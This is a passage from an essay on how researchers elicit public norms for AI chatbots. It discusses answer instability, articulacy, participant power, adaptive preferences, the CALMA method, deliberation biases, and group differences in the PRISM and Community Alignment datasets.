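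Averaging a person's repeated answers, or taking the most common one, works well against random slips. If each answer independently has a 14% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about 5% of the time. Slips may not be independent if people remember their earlier answers or if the same misleading phrase appears each time. Both methods also ignore the order of the answers, so they treat a participant who changed her mind the same as one who was unsure.

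The remaining option is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, if either. This is the only option in which participants say whether their change was a mistake or an improvement, which choices alone can't reveal. Keswani and colleagues likewise call for data on people's reasons as well as their choices. But reflection is another round of questions, with its own cues. People may defend an answer just to look consistent, and whoever selects the arguments they reflect on has considerable influence over their conclusions.

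If people build their answers when asked, some influence is unavoidable. Slovic quotes a paper he wrote earlier with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, which says that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists" but as architects. On this view, researchers should help people build an answer they can defend, and be open about how they did it. That seems right for norms that will govern many people, such as who gets a kidney or what a chatbot says to someone in crisis. Researchers could use the answers people endorse on reflection and publish their first answers alongside, so that others can see how much the process changed them.

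The extra work isn't always worthwhile. Boerstler and colleagues think that one session may be enough when the answer is clear or when 80–90% stability will do, as in a choice between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. Choosing a chatbot's default tone is arguably closer to that kind of decision, especially if users can change it. But researchers tend to ask the public about hard cases, where a single answer is least likely to last. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and STELA's researchers chose borderline dialogues.

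## What does each method assume about a participant's ability and power to speak?

A participant whose answers keep changing may have no settled norm, may have one she can't put into words, or may have one but see no point in explaining it because nothing she says will affect the result. People vary a lot in articulacy, the skill of putting norms into words, and in agency, which includes the power to set or refuse the question, change its terms and affect what happens to the answer. A study can recruit the right people and still learn little from those who have less of either.

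### Finding the words

Suppose a chatbot tells every user who mentions abortion to take some time to reflect. One participant calls this annoying. When an interviewer asks her to say more, she decides "condescending" is a better word, because the advice implies that the user hasn't already thought about the issue. She may have found a more accurate name for what she felt, or the word may have led her to a new objection.

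Charles Taylor, whose definition of values underlies Moral Graph Elicitation, argues in *What Is Human Agency?* that putting a vague value into words both makes it clearer and partly changes it. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, he writes that becoming lucid about oneself "changes the object known". But he doesn't think people can make any description of themselves true by believing it, because they can also deceive themselves. The participant who settles on "condescending" may be more offended than before, and may start noticing condescension in other replies. She could also try "sexist" and find that it's the wrong word.

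Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, traces Taylor's essay to a 1976 paper, which Taylor revised in 1985. The essay distinguishes weak from strong evaluation. Someone who picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry because she feels like vanilla is making a weak evaluation. If she drops the ice cream to save a drowning child, she is making a strong evaluation, because she regards the desire to save the child as worthier than the desire to eat. In Meijer's example, she could switch to strawberry tomorrow without thinking about it, but it would be frightening if she stopped caring about drowning people.

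A preference for short replies is usually a weak evaluation, so a participant may have nothing to add to her ranking. The view that a chatbot shouldn't steer a pregnant teenager is a strong one, and the participant's words matter because they indicate what she would count as steering. An interviewer's choice of words can also do the most harm here because, if Taylor is right, suggesting "paternalistic" may both help a participant understand her objection and change it. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, complains that Taylor never properly explains what articulation is, and researchers can't use Taylor's account to distinguish a helpful word from a leading one. They could at least offer several competing words and see which ones the participant rejects.

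### Norms that people can't state

Most native English speakers would say "a big red ball" and notice something wrong with "a red big ball", but few could give the rule. Some social norms are tacit in the same way. People follow them and object when others break them, but can't state them. For example, most of us would notice if a chatbot joked too early in a conversation with someone whose mother had just died, but we couldn't say how many messages it should have waited.

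Scripter quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who observed that the verdicts of conscience need not be in words. Baier suspected that philosophers who make students defend every moral intuition with a universal rule may be more muddled than the students. *Beyond Words* (Ebels-Duggan, 2017) defends a similar view. It compares a student who believes that Shakespeare is a great writer because his name is on a list of great writers with one who has come to love the plays. The second student has better reasons, even if he can't say what they are. A teacher couldn't state them in full either, or the student could have learned to appreciate Shakespeare from the explanation alone. Ebels-Duggan thinks the same is true of love for a particular person and most religious commitments.

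On this view, people can have good reasons without being able to report them, because reporting them takes education and practice. A researcher who gives more weight to well-argued answers will therefore tend to favour educated people, whether or not their norms are better.

Asking for reasons can also change the answer. In an experiment published in 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams correlated at 0.55 with those of trained experts. Among students who first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. Nobody can run the same test on norms, because there is no panel of trained experts to compare answers with on a question like abortion. But people who have to give reasons may well move towards whatever is easiest to justify. Ebels-Duggan describes philosophy students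 who won't agree that torture is wrong until someone gives them an argument. She thinks they don't really doubt it and are responding to what the classroom rewards. Participants might respond in the same way to an interviewer who keeps asking "why?"

This doesn't mean that developers should adopt every norm that a participant feels strongly about. Ebels-Duggan's examples mostly concern how people live their own lives, and she leaves the consequences for political argument to later work. A rule for a chatbot affects millions of users who haven't had the participant's experiences, and they can reasonably ask what the rule is based on. A hospice nurse may know how to talk to dying people without being able to explain it. Researchers could show her sample replies and ask her to choose among them or correct them, then ask other nurses whether they agree. Somebody would still have to write the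 rule, and the nurse may be unable to tell from reading it whether it captures what she knows.

### When a group has no shared words

In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept making sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had left, and could only give "personal reasons". The authorities refused her claim. Later she met other women with similar experiences, and when the group looked for a name for what had happened to them, someone suggested "sexual harassment".

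This is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's main example of hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts unfairly prevents people from making sense of their experience or explaining it to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* contrasts this with testimonial injustice, in which a listener believes a speaker less because of prejudice. A researcher who doesn't take a participant seriously could correct this by listening better. But if the participant has no words for what she wants to say, an empty text box isn't enough, and good listening may not be either.

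Some philosophers have objected that a society has more than one stock of concepts. A marginalised group may have good words that outsiders don't know or refuse to use. If a group has no words yet, its members need time together to compare experiences, as Wood's group did, and individual interviews could miss the problem. If the group already has its own words, researchers need people who understand those words to code the answers. A language model that merges similar statements could easily replace an unfamiliar term with a familiar one, which would remove the group's distinction from the results.

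Chatbots may create new gaps of this kind. People who dislike a chatbot's constant agreement can now call it "sycophancy", a term that AI researchers popularised. Before they knew the word, some may have reported only that the replies felt insincere, and a developer might have responded by making the chatbot sound warmer.

### Adapting the questions

Much of the evidence on people whom word-based methods serve badly comes from older research on interviewing rather than from studies of AI. It shows that simpler questions, such as yes-or-no questions for people who have trouble with open ones, aren't always easier to answer well. In a study published in 1981, Carol Sigelman and colleagues asked people with intellectual disabilities pairs of opposite questions, such as whether they were usually happy and whether they were usually sad, and many said yes to both.

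A related problem is that children may answer questions that make no sense. In 1980, Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve reported that nearly all the young children they asked answered questions like "Is milk bigger than water?" Amanda Waterman and colleagues later found that when nonsense questions were open, such as what feet have for breakfast, children mostly said they didn't know. A child who says yes when asked if a chatbot should keep secrets may therefore be expressing a norm or just being polite. Asking the opposite question later in the interview is an easy way to check.

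Talking Mats, a method developed in Scotland, uses pictures to reduce the need for words. An interviewer hands over picture symbols one at a time, and the participant places each one under a symbol for good, bad or unsure. Joan Murphy and Lois Cameron found that many people with intellectual disabilities communicated more and better information this way than by their usual means. But the interviewer has to choose the pictures, and abstract ideas are hard to draw. A picture of a locked door might represent privacy to one person and confinement to another. A participant who places a picture of a chatbot talking to a doctor under "good" hasn't necessarily agreed that the chatbot may do this without asking her first.

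Help with answering carries a bigger risk. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing. The method spread quickly around 1990, when people thought unable to use language seemed to produce fluent sentences. In a test published in 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues showed pictures to twelve autistic people and their helpers. Sometimes the participant and helper saw different pictures without knowing it. Participants never correctly named a picture that only they had seen, but they sometimes typed the name of one that only the helper had seen. The helpers had been writing the answers, apparently without realising it.

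This finding doesn't apply to people who operate a communication device on their own. Their main difficulty is speed, because composing a sentence can take minutes, and in a group the conversation will have moved on by then. Language models can speed this up by turning a few typed words into a full sentence. In a 2023 study, Stephanie Valencia and colleagues tried such tools with 12 users of communication devices. Participants saw that the tools could save time and effort, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own way of speaking.

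For norm elicitation, the content of a model's expansion matters even more than its style. If someone types "chatbot no tell mum", a model might expand it to "Chatbots should respect users' confidentiality", which is a much broader rule. The person may accept it because correcting it would take another five minutes. Anyone who approves a values card drafted by GPT-4 could similarly endorse something they didn't mean. To check who wrote a statement, researchers could adapt Wheeler's test by giving the model a slightly different question from the one the participant sees. If the finished statement answers the model's question, it didn't come from the participant.

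When people can't answer even with help, researchers may turn to a proxy, such as a parent or carer. Even proxies who know someone well are often wrong about what that person wants. David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted a patient's wishes about medical treatment 68% of the time. Proxies may also have a stake in the answer, as a parent does when speaking for a teenager about whether a chatbot should share information with parents. It would be more honest to record that answer as the parent's norm and look for other evidence of the teenager's.

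Schooling affects how people respond to invented cases. In the early 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told farmers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. People without schooling often wouldn't answer, and one said that he had only ever seen a black bear. His reply would count as a missing answer in a vignette survey, but it doesn't show that he couldn't reason from the premises. He may have had sensible reservations about discussing things he hadn't seen. Maria Dias and colleagues reported in 2005 that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned much better from unfamiliar premises when these were set on a distant planet, which made it clear that the task was to pretend.

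Translation can also change a norm. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that the English word "fair" has no exact equivalent in other European languages, and German has borrowed it. A translator asking whether a chatbot should be fair must therefore choose between words closer to "just", "equal" or "decent", and people may answer each version differently. The problem is worse for languages with little written material, because machine translation is usually poorer and the research team may have nobody who can spot its mistakes. If speakers first write the questions in their own language and these are then translated into English, the researchers rely on the translation instead of the participants, and they know that it may be inexact.

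### Learning norms from what a community accepts

Researchers can infer norms from behaviour instead of asking questions. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) does this with online communities, whose members show what they consider appropriate by replying to some posts, ignoring others and removing a few.

Their method first turns every reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar wording and meaning lie close together. When someone writes a new post, the software finds the most similar earlier posts (150 of them in the main tests) and looks at the replies the community accepted there. It then scores any possible reply to the new post by how close it lies to those accepted replies:

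score = average of exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here d is the distance to one accepted reply, and σ sets how quickly the score falls as that distance grows. Suppose σ is 1 and there are three accepted replies. A reply at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from them scores 0.60, while one at distances of 2, 2 and 2.5 scores 0.10. The software treats the first as the one the community would prefer, and uses many such pairs to train a language model, as a developer would use labellers' choices.

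Gerard and Volkova tested the scores on seven Reddit communities where members' votes showed which of two replies they preferred. The preferred reply had the higher score in 57–72% of pairs, depending on the community. A model trained on such votes identified the preferred reply in 65–80% of pairs. The scores were nearly as accurate as the trained model on a history forum (72% against 74%) but not on a cooking forum (57% against 72%), and they tended to be more accurate where voters agreed more strongly. Comparing each reply with a random sample from the whole forum was less accurate, which suggests that norms depend on the situation even within one community.

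In this test, however, the collection of earlier replies included both preferred and less preferred replies. The scores therefore measured how typical a reply was, and typical replies were somewhat more popular. This helps with prediction but doesn't show that people voted for a reply because it followed a norm.

The researchers then trained models for communities where asking for preferences could do harm, including support groups for people with eating disorders. Other language models judged which replies were more relevant and sounded more like the community. The researchers had first checked such judgements against human experts' judgements on 200 examples. The new method won 54–58% of comparisons with a model trained to imitate the community's posts, according to the paper's table. (The text gives 58.8% for one community where the table gives 53.8%.) This is a small gain, and sounding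 authentic is a worrying aim here because a reply that encourages someone to skip meals could sound authentic in some of these groups. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that the method reproduces harmful norms, and say that it isn't ready to be a general way of aligning models.

This method can pick up tacit norms because nobody has to describe them. But it depends on people who post, reply or vote, so members who only read and those who have left contribute nothing. If a support forum has 600 members who like blunt advice and 400 who hate it, and 300 of the 400 leave, the share who like it rises from 60% to 86% although nobody has changed their mind. The people who left clearly expressed a norm by leaving, but their departure makes the community look more united. Moderators and organised groups of voters can also influence what counts as accepted.

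Members also have no say in the process, because nobody asks them a question they could object to, and many will never know that a model has learned from their posts. Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance is neither endorsement nor consent. They recommend consulting sensitive communities before using the method and letting people opt out where possible. Consultation would bring back some of the need to be articulate that the method was meant to avoid.

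### Who sets the question and owns the answer?

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. It ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power people have over the outcome. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, aim to win people over or cure them of their complaints. Arnstein regarded the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because people may speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

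Most norm elicitation for AI would count as consultation. OpenAI's participants gave their views, and internal reviewers decided what to do with those views. The former prisoners who wrote rules for their own chatbot with CIP were probably closer to partnership, since the chatbot checked its replies against those rules. A method can also give people a lot of power at one step and little at another. For example, Polis lets participants add statements to the agenda, but the organisers choose the topic and can remove statements.

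Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by how much power citizens have, but a method on a lower rung can still be the better choice. Some people would rather answer a ten-minute survey than help to govern a chatbot, and citizen control by a few enthusiasts may be worse for everyone else than a careful consultation. Arnstein pointed out that neither citizens nor those in power are a single bloc, so a community can control a project while some of its members have no influence.

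Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, describe what it would take to give communities more power in AI projects for social good. They say the community should first decide whether to use AI at all. Surveys about how a chatbot should counsel patients rarely let participants answer that it shouldn't. They also say community representatives should be able to end the project and the partnership. An ordinary survey participant can stop at any time, but this only removes her own answers, and the system still goes ahead.

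Bondi and colleagues argue that researchers must compensate participants in some way and credit those who significantly shape a design, as co-authors if necessary. Like STELA's researchers, they worry that participation will otherwise be extractive. Payment deals with only part of this objection, because a fair hourly wage gives a crowdworker who writes rubrics no more influence over the product. More influence usually takes more time, and people with two jobs and young children have the least to spare. A long partnership may therefore have fewer low-income participants than a short, well-paid survey.

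Participants can also lose control over how their answers are used, as OpenAI's participants did when it published theirs. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of spoken Māori from the community in ten days in 2018 and used the recordings to build speech recognition. Unlike OpenAI, it kept control of what it collected, and it allows others to use the recordings only in ways that benefit Māori. A community could license its written norms on similar terms, although norms are much easier to copy than voices.

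A group with real power still has to settle its own disagreements. Bondi and colleagues imagine a community in which most people vote for a polluting factory by a river, while those who live at the site object. They reject a simple majority vote and recommend discussion aimed at decisions that everyone can reasonably accept. They also list ways to contribute that depend less on argument, including games, storytelling, acting out a proposed design and drawing diagrams of how a problem works. Their framework consists mainly of questions for researchers, and they don't compare it with other approaches, so it is hard to know how often such discussions would end in agreement, though I doubt they would in the factory case.

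### Wanting less because one expects less

Participants with plenty of power to speak may still ask for very little, because they have adjusted their preferences to what they think they can get. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. In Aesop's fable, for example, a fox decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives adaptive preferences as one reason not to align AI with people's preferences alone, because a system could then act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

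The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, that asked widowed people about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said it was poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, even though they were not in better health. Sen argued that the widows had learned to accept deprivation as normal. A developer who relied on such answers would design a health service for the widowers and overlook the widows' needs.

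Users could lower their expectations of chatbots in a similar way. Someone whose language chatbots have always handled badly may ask only for fewer spelling mistakes, while an English speaker asks for wit. People who have seen companies ignore complaints may not bother to propose a right of appeal. Inferring norms from behaviour doesn't solve this problem, since *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* points out that choices are informative only about options people encounter. Averaging many answers doesn't correct for it either, because everyone in the same position may have lowered their expectations.

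Researchers could show participants a better system before asking what they want, or ask what they would demand if they were sure of getting it. If their demands rise sharply, they had probably lowered their original answers to fit what they expected to get. Following Sen's capabilities approach, Bondi and colleagues prefer to ask what people are able to do and be rather than how satisfied they are. But they want the community to decide which abilities matter, so low expectations could also affect that choice.

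Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an answer as adaptive because they dislike it. A religious woman who wants a chatbot to tell her daughter to consult a priest about abortion may have thought about this more carefully than the researchers have. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layered, with some about the moment and others expressing long-term commitments. If someone's modest request fits her other commitments and she still makes it after considering the alternatives, researchers have little reason to overrule it.

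### Letting participants choose the criteria

Asking participants to rate a reply for helpfulness assumes that helpfulness is what matters. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) wanted participants to decide for themselves what to judge. They tried their method with two groups, MIT students and professionals from India, and each group worked out what mattered in a chatbot that teaches history.

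The process has four stages. First, participants learn about the chatbot's purpose and how to label its behaviour, with practice examples from an unrelated subject to avoid suggesting answers. Second, they chat with a model about any topic within its purpose. The Indian group asked about ancient civilisations, colonial rule and Kashmir, while the MIT group asked about the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the history of the American South. Third, they each label the values they see in the replies and group their labels. Finally, they meet to agree on the most relevant criteria.

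In one reply, the model described Thanksgiving as a harvest festival dating back to a meal the Pilgrims shared with the Wampanoag in 1621. MIT participants gave the reply labels including "factual", "dry", "incomplete", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". A survey asking them to rate its accuracy would have missed most of this. Both groups often used the word "bias", but the Indian group mainly meant religious and colonial bias and the MIT group racial and cultural framing. If the researchers had merged the labels without asking participants what they meant, they would have wrongly concluded that the groups agreed. The MIT group also distinguished "helpful bias" from "unhelpful bias", which few ready-made scales would do.

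The discussions also showed where a criterion should apply. One participant's view was much closer to a norm than "be less Western". They thought the chatbot should obviously answer George Washington if an American high school student asks who the first president was, but should mention Korea and China as well as Gutenberg if someone asks who invented printing.

Participants were free to invent their own criteria, but they had to be very articulate to do it well. At first, they produced labels such as "summary", "introduction" and "conclusion", which describe a reply without judging it. The labels got better after Soni and colleagues improved the training. Participants may have learned to express what they already valued, or they may have learned what sort of label the researchers wanted. Students at MIT and working professionals are also unusually well prepared for such a task. Soni and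 colleagues didn't choose them to be representative, and suggest that teachers in poorly funded schools might raise quite different concerns.

Participants' control had limits too. The researchers chose the history chatbot and the people who would discuss it, and the pilot went no further than producing a list of criteria. Soni and colleagues propose training a model on such criteria and letting people from the same group compare it with an ordinary one. Until someone does this, it's unclear whether participants' criteria lead to chatbots they prefer. For larger groups, they suggest using software to cluster the labels, which would give some of the interpretation back to the researchers.

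### Confident speakers

CALMA ends in a group discussion, and Soni and colleagues warn that such discussions can reproduce society's inequalities. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that this is a general problem, because some people are better at making their arguments sound reasonable and some are listened to more readily whatever they say. Including everyone in the discussion doesn't change this. In studies of American juries, men and people of higher social status talked more and were more likely to become forepersons. Sanders proposed more use of testimony, in which people tell their own stories without having to seek common ground.

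In *Communication and the Other* (1996), the philosopher Iris Young made the related argument that the accepted style of deliberation favours assertive, formal, general and unemotional speech, which is the style of well-educated men in particular. A woman who describes crying after a chatbot lectured her about abortion may then be counted as sharing a feeling, while a man who says chatbots should respect autonomy is counted as making an argument. Young wanted deliberation to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling.

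Many defenders of deliberation have accepted part of this. The political theorist John Dryzek would admit stories and rhetoric as long as they coerce no one and connect a particular experience to something more general. This condition is reasonable if the aim is a rule for everybody, but a participant has to be articulate to make the connection. A moderator could help by asking the group, rather than the storyteller, what rule would have prevented the problem.

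The rules of a discussion also affect who speaks. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) had 94 groups of five choose a principle for redistributing money. When women were a minority and the group decided by majority vote, they spoke for much less than an equal share of the time. The gap disappeared when the group had to be unanimous. It is harder to ignore a woman whose agreement the others need. However, requiring unanimity also lets one stubborn person block a rule that everyone else needs.

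The best evidence against Sanders's worry comes from deliberative polls. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and colleagues (2022) examined 21 of them, with 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. On average, groups showed little or no tendency to move towards the initial opinions of men or of richer and better-educated members. Fishkin developed this kind of poll, so he has a stake in the result, but the dataset is large. Deliberative polls have briefings and trained moderators, while many focus groups on AI have less of both. The finding also concerns changes of opinion, so it doesn't rule out the problem in STELA, where talkative people had more chances to add rules.

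Separate sessions can help people who would be a small minority in a mixed group. STELA held separate discussions for each community, and Soni and colleagues suggest small sessions for people with particular experiences, perhaps with researchers or advocates who can draw attention to marginalised views. These advocates are proxies, and may misrepresent the people they speak for. Collecting written comments before the discussion, as STELA also did, is a simpler precaution. A recording or a private conversation would work better for people who can't write easily.

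### What each method requires

The table describes the usual form of each method. Researchers can change much about a method, for instance by reading questions aloud or letting participants revise the final rules.

| Method | What participants must be able to express | What power they have | Who is likely to go unheard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with fixed answers | A choice between options they understand | They choose an answer or stop | People whose view isn't an option, and people who say yes to questions they don't follow |
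| Written statements and votes | A short rule that strangers can understand | They add to the agenda, but organisers can remove or merge statements | People who write with difficulty or lack a shared word for the problem |
| Interview | Their reasons, and when a rule applies | They can question the question, but rarely see the coding | People with tacit norms, and people who distrust the interviewer |
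| Invented scenario | A judgement about a case they have to imagine | They judge the case, but rarely change it | People who won't judge what they haven't seen, and people whose problem isn't in the scenario |
| Design probe | An experience, in words, pictures or objects | They choose what to record, while researchers interpret it | People with little spare time, and people whose material researchers misread |
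| Group discussion | An argument or story, in front of others | They can challenge each other and the wording, while organisers usually set the topic | Quiet people, slow speakers and people with low status in the group |
| CALMA | Labels for a chatbot's behaviour, and a case for them | They choose the criteria, but not the chatbot's purpose or what happens next | People without the time or training to label replies |
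| Learning from what a community accepts | No norm, but they have to post, reply or vote | Usually none, and they may not know about it | Silent members and people who have left |

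## Do different groups ask for different norms?

The Indian professionals and MIT students who tried CALMA meant different things by "bias". Contrasts like this raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the groups' average answers differ, how much of the total disagreement is between groups rather than within them, and whether acting on the difference would change what a model does. In a single survey, the average answers can differ, and acting on that difference can change what the model does, even when very little of the disagreement is between groups.

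### Averages and individuals

Suppose 1,000 people in the north of a country and 1,000 in the south rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable it is for a chatbot to give its opinion on abortion. The average is 60 in the north and 50 in the south. The standard deviation is 25 in each region, so roughly two thirds of people are within 25 points of their region's average. With samples this large, the 10-point gap is about nine times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

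Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much people differ. It splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

Each region's average is 5 points from the overall average of 55, so the variance between groups is 5², or 25. The variance within groups is 25², or 625. The share of the variance that lies between groups is therefore

25 ÷ (25 + 625) = 3.8%

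More than 96% of the disagreement is among people from the same region. Someone who guesses a rating of 55 for everybody will typically be off by 25.5 points, and knowing each person's region reduces the error only to 25. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen southerner will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen northerner about 39% of the time.

A share this small can still matter to a developer. Suppose the survey also asks whether a chatbot should give its opinion when a user requests it, and 60% say yes in the north and 45% in the south. Region accounts for about 2% of the variance in these answers, and guessing each person's answer from their region would be right only 57.5% of the time. But the share of variance doesn't measure whether the regions' majorities differ. Here they do, so a developer who let each region decide by majority vote would set opposite defaults.

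Noise also makes the measured share smaller than it would be for people's settled views. If people answer inconsistently, as many did in the kidney surveys, their inconsistencies count as disagreement within groups.

### What 1,500 people asked for

Much of the research on group differences uses PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. Samples of 300 in Britain and 300 in the United States roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and the rest came from 33 smaller national studies. Participants first described in their own words how an AI model should behave. They then held about six conversations each, some on any subject they chose and others on their values or something controversial, and rated replies from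 21 models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Groups differed in what they talked about, but their topics overlapped a great deal. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans. Yet 84% of the clusters of very similar opening prompts came from people at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. In one cluster, people asked whether God exists, and seven of them were religious and seven were not. People who asked the same thing also rated replies differently.

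Kirk and colleagues tested whether such differences would affect a developer's decisions by simulating a small group choosing one model for everybody. Models chosen by 100 American men tended to suit the population less well than models chosen by 100 people from the representative American sample. Models chosen by 100 white Americans seemed to suit the population slightly better on average, but suited non-white Americans less well. Many people would have preferred a different model no matter who chose. When the most popular model appeared alongside up to three others, American participants liked it best only 45% of the time.

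The instructions that participants wrote before their conversations are closer to norms than their ratings are. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded all 1,500 for the values they mentioned. These are some of the counts:

| Wish | For | Against | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Be helpful and friendly | 348 | 6 | 8 |
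| Be polite | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Protect people from harm | 319 | 0 | 10 |
| Behave like a human | 131 | 76 | 22 |
| Have guardrails | 106 | 38 | 18 |
| Influence users' opinions | 12 | 265 | 5 |

Truthfulness was the only wish that more than a quarter of participants mentioned, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources or the consensus of experts. Others wanted every side of an issue so that they could decide for themselves, and a smaller number wanted unpopular knowledge or knowledge they thought others would censor. A developer who adds "be truthful" to a ruleset will please nearly everyone until the model has to answer a question on which many users disagree with the expert consensus.

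Participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should seem human. One was tired of "cold and robotic responses", while another wanted it to "maintain a distance". Several proposed conditional rules, such as that the chatbot should never sound human unless someone asks it to. A developer could satisfy people on both sides by following that rule, but asking participants to choose between two replies would not have revealed it.

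Some of these wishes varied by demographic group. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for a helpful, friendly chatbot. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to mention truthfulness.

The gender gap is similar to the one in the invented example. If half the participants were men, a gap of this size would mean that about 17% of men and 29% of everyone else asked for friendliness, and gender would account for roughly 2% of the variance in who asked for it. Anyone who assumed that a woman in this sample had asked for a friendly chatbot would be wrong about seven times in ten.

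Even these gaps are uncertain. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the analysis exploratory. They used the same data to choose the traits and to test them, which makes chance patterns look more convincing than they are. People wrote only about 40 words on average, so a Latin American who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted and used the space for something else.

The instructions do seem to have lasted. In 2025, 530 of the participants returned for a follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). When shown what they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may be reluctant to reject what they wrote, but those who edited their instructions mostly made small changes, even though daily use of language models in this group had risen from 5% to 32%. General wishes may be more stable than verdicts on hard cases.

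### When every reply is much the same

People with different norms can make identical choices if the options don't differ in any way that matters to them. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. One person might want a reply that draws on the user's faith, and another might find this intrusive. If they are shown four replies and all are secular, both have to choose by clarity or length and may well pick the same one.

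Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that different groups often ask for different norms. They first had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant picked one of four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. One reply was an ordinary response from a Llama model. The researchers had selected two others to express opposite values and a third to express a balance between them.

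Most of the prompts dealt with two contrasts that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One is between traditional, often religious values and secular, rational ones. The other is between "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, and "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

In all five countries, most people's choices were fairly balanced overall, but substantial minorities leaned towards each combination of these values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' responses nearly always favoured secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

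Some of the variation within countries is probably noise, because each score is based on only about seven choices. If people picked at random among the three selected replies, their scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and some people would appear to have firm traditional or secular leanings. But the models' replies fell almost entirely on one side, which noise can't explain.

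Developers usually produce candidate replies by running a model several times. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival reply from 30% to 53%. They then tried to train models towards each of the four values, using an AI judge to pick the reply that best fitted the value. Training on ordinary replies, including PRISM's original ones, hardly changed the models. Models fine-tuned on the varied replies beat the originals in about 70–90% of comparisons.

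They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies, whereas in PRISM each participant rated replies to their own conversation. Participants also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

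The share of disagreement that falls between groups therefore depends partly on what participants are asked to judge. PRISM's replies may understate how much its participants differ. Replies that researchers chose for expressing opposite values could make differences look larger than they would be in ordinary use.

### Ratings of safety and offence

Other studies ask people whether a text is unsafe or offensive. Developers use the answers, which are not themselves norms, to decide what a model should refuse to say. Two datasets made it easier to compare groups. DICES (2023) contains many ratings of each chatbot conversation from people in the United States and India. For D3CODE (2024), about 4,300 people in more than ten countries rated how offensive online comments were.

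Early results on demographics were mixed. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 people rate Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Black participants rated them about 0.3 points more offensive than white participants did, while women and men barely differed. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found that knowing raters' demographics improved predictions of their individual ratings by 10%, and that adding their survey answers raised this to 22%. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports only a weak link between ratings and demographics in the DICES dataset. Agreement among all the raters was also low, at 0.24 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

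Some of the early differences may have come from a few unusual people. Each participant in Pei and Jurgens's study rated about 50 comments. If two members of a ten-person group find nearly everything offensive, they contribute about 100 high ratings. In an analysis that treats the ratings as independent, those two people's habits will look like a trait of the whole group.

To avoid this, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four datasets with a separate baseline for each rater. No demographic group remained clearly harsher or more lenient overall in Pei and Jurgens's data or in a separate hate speech dataset. In D3CODE, concern for protecting others from harm, a moral attitude that people in any country can hold, was the only personal characteristic that made a clear difference by itself in both halves of the data.

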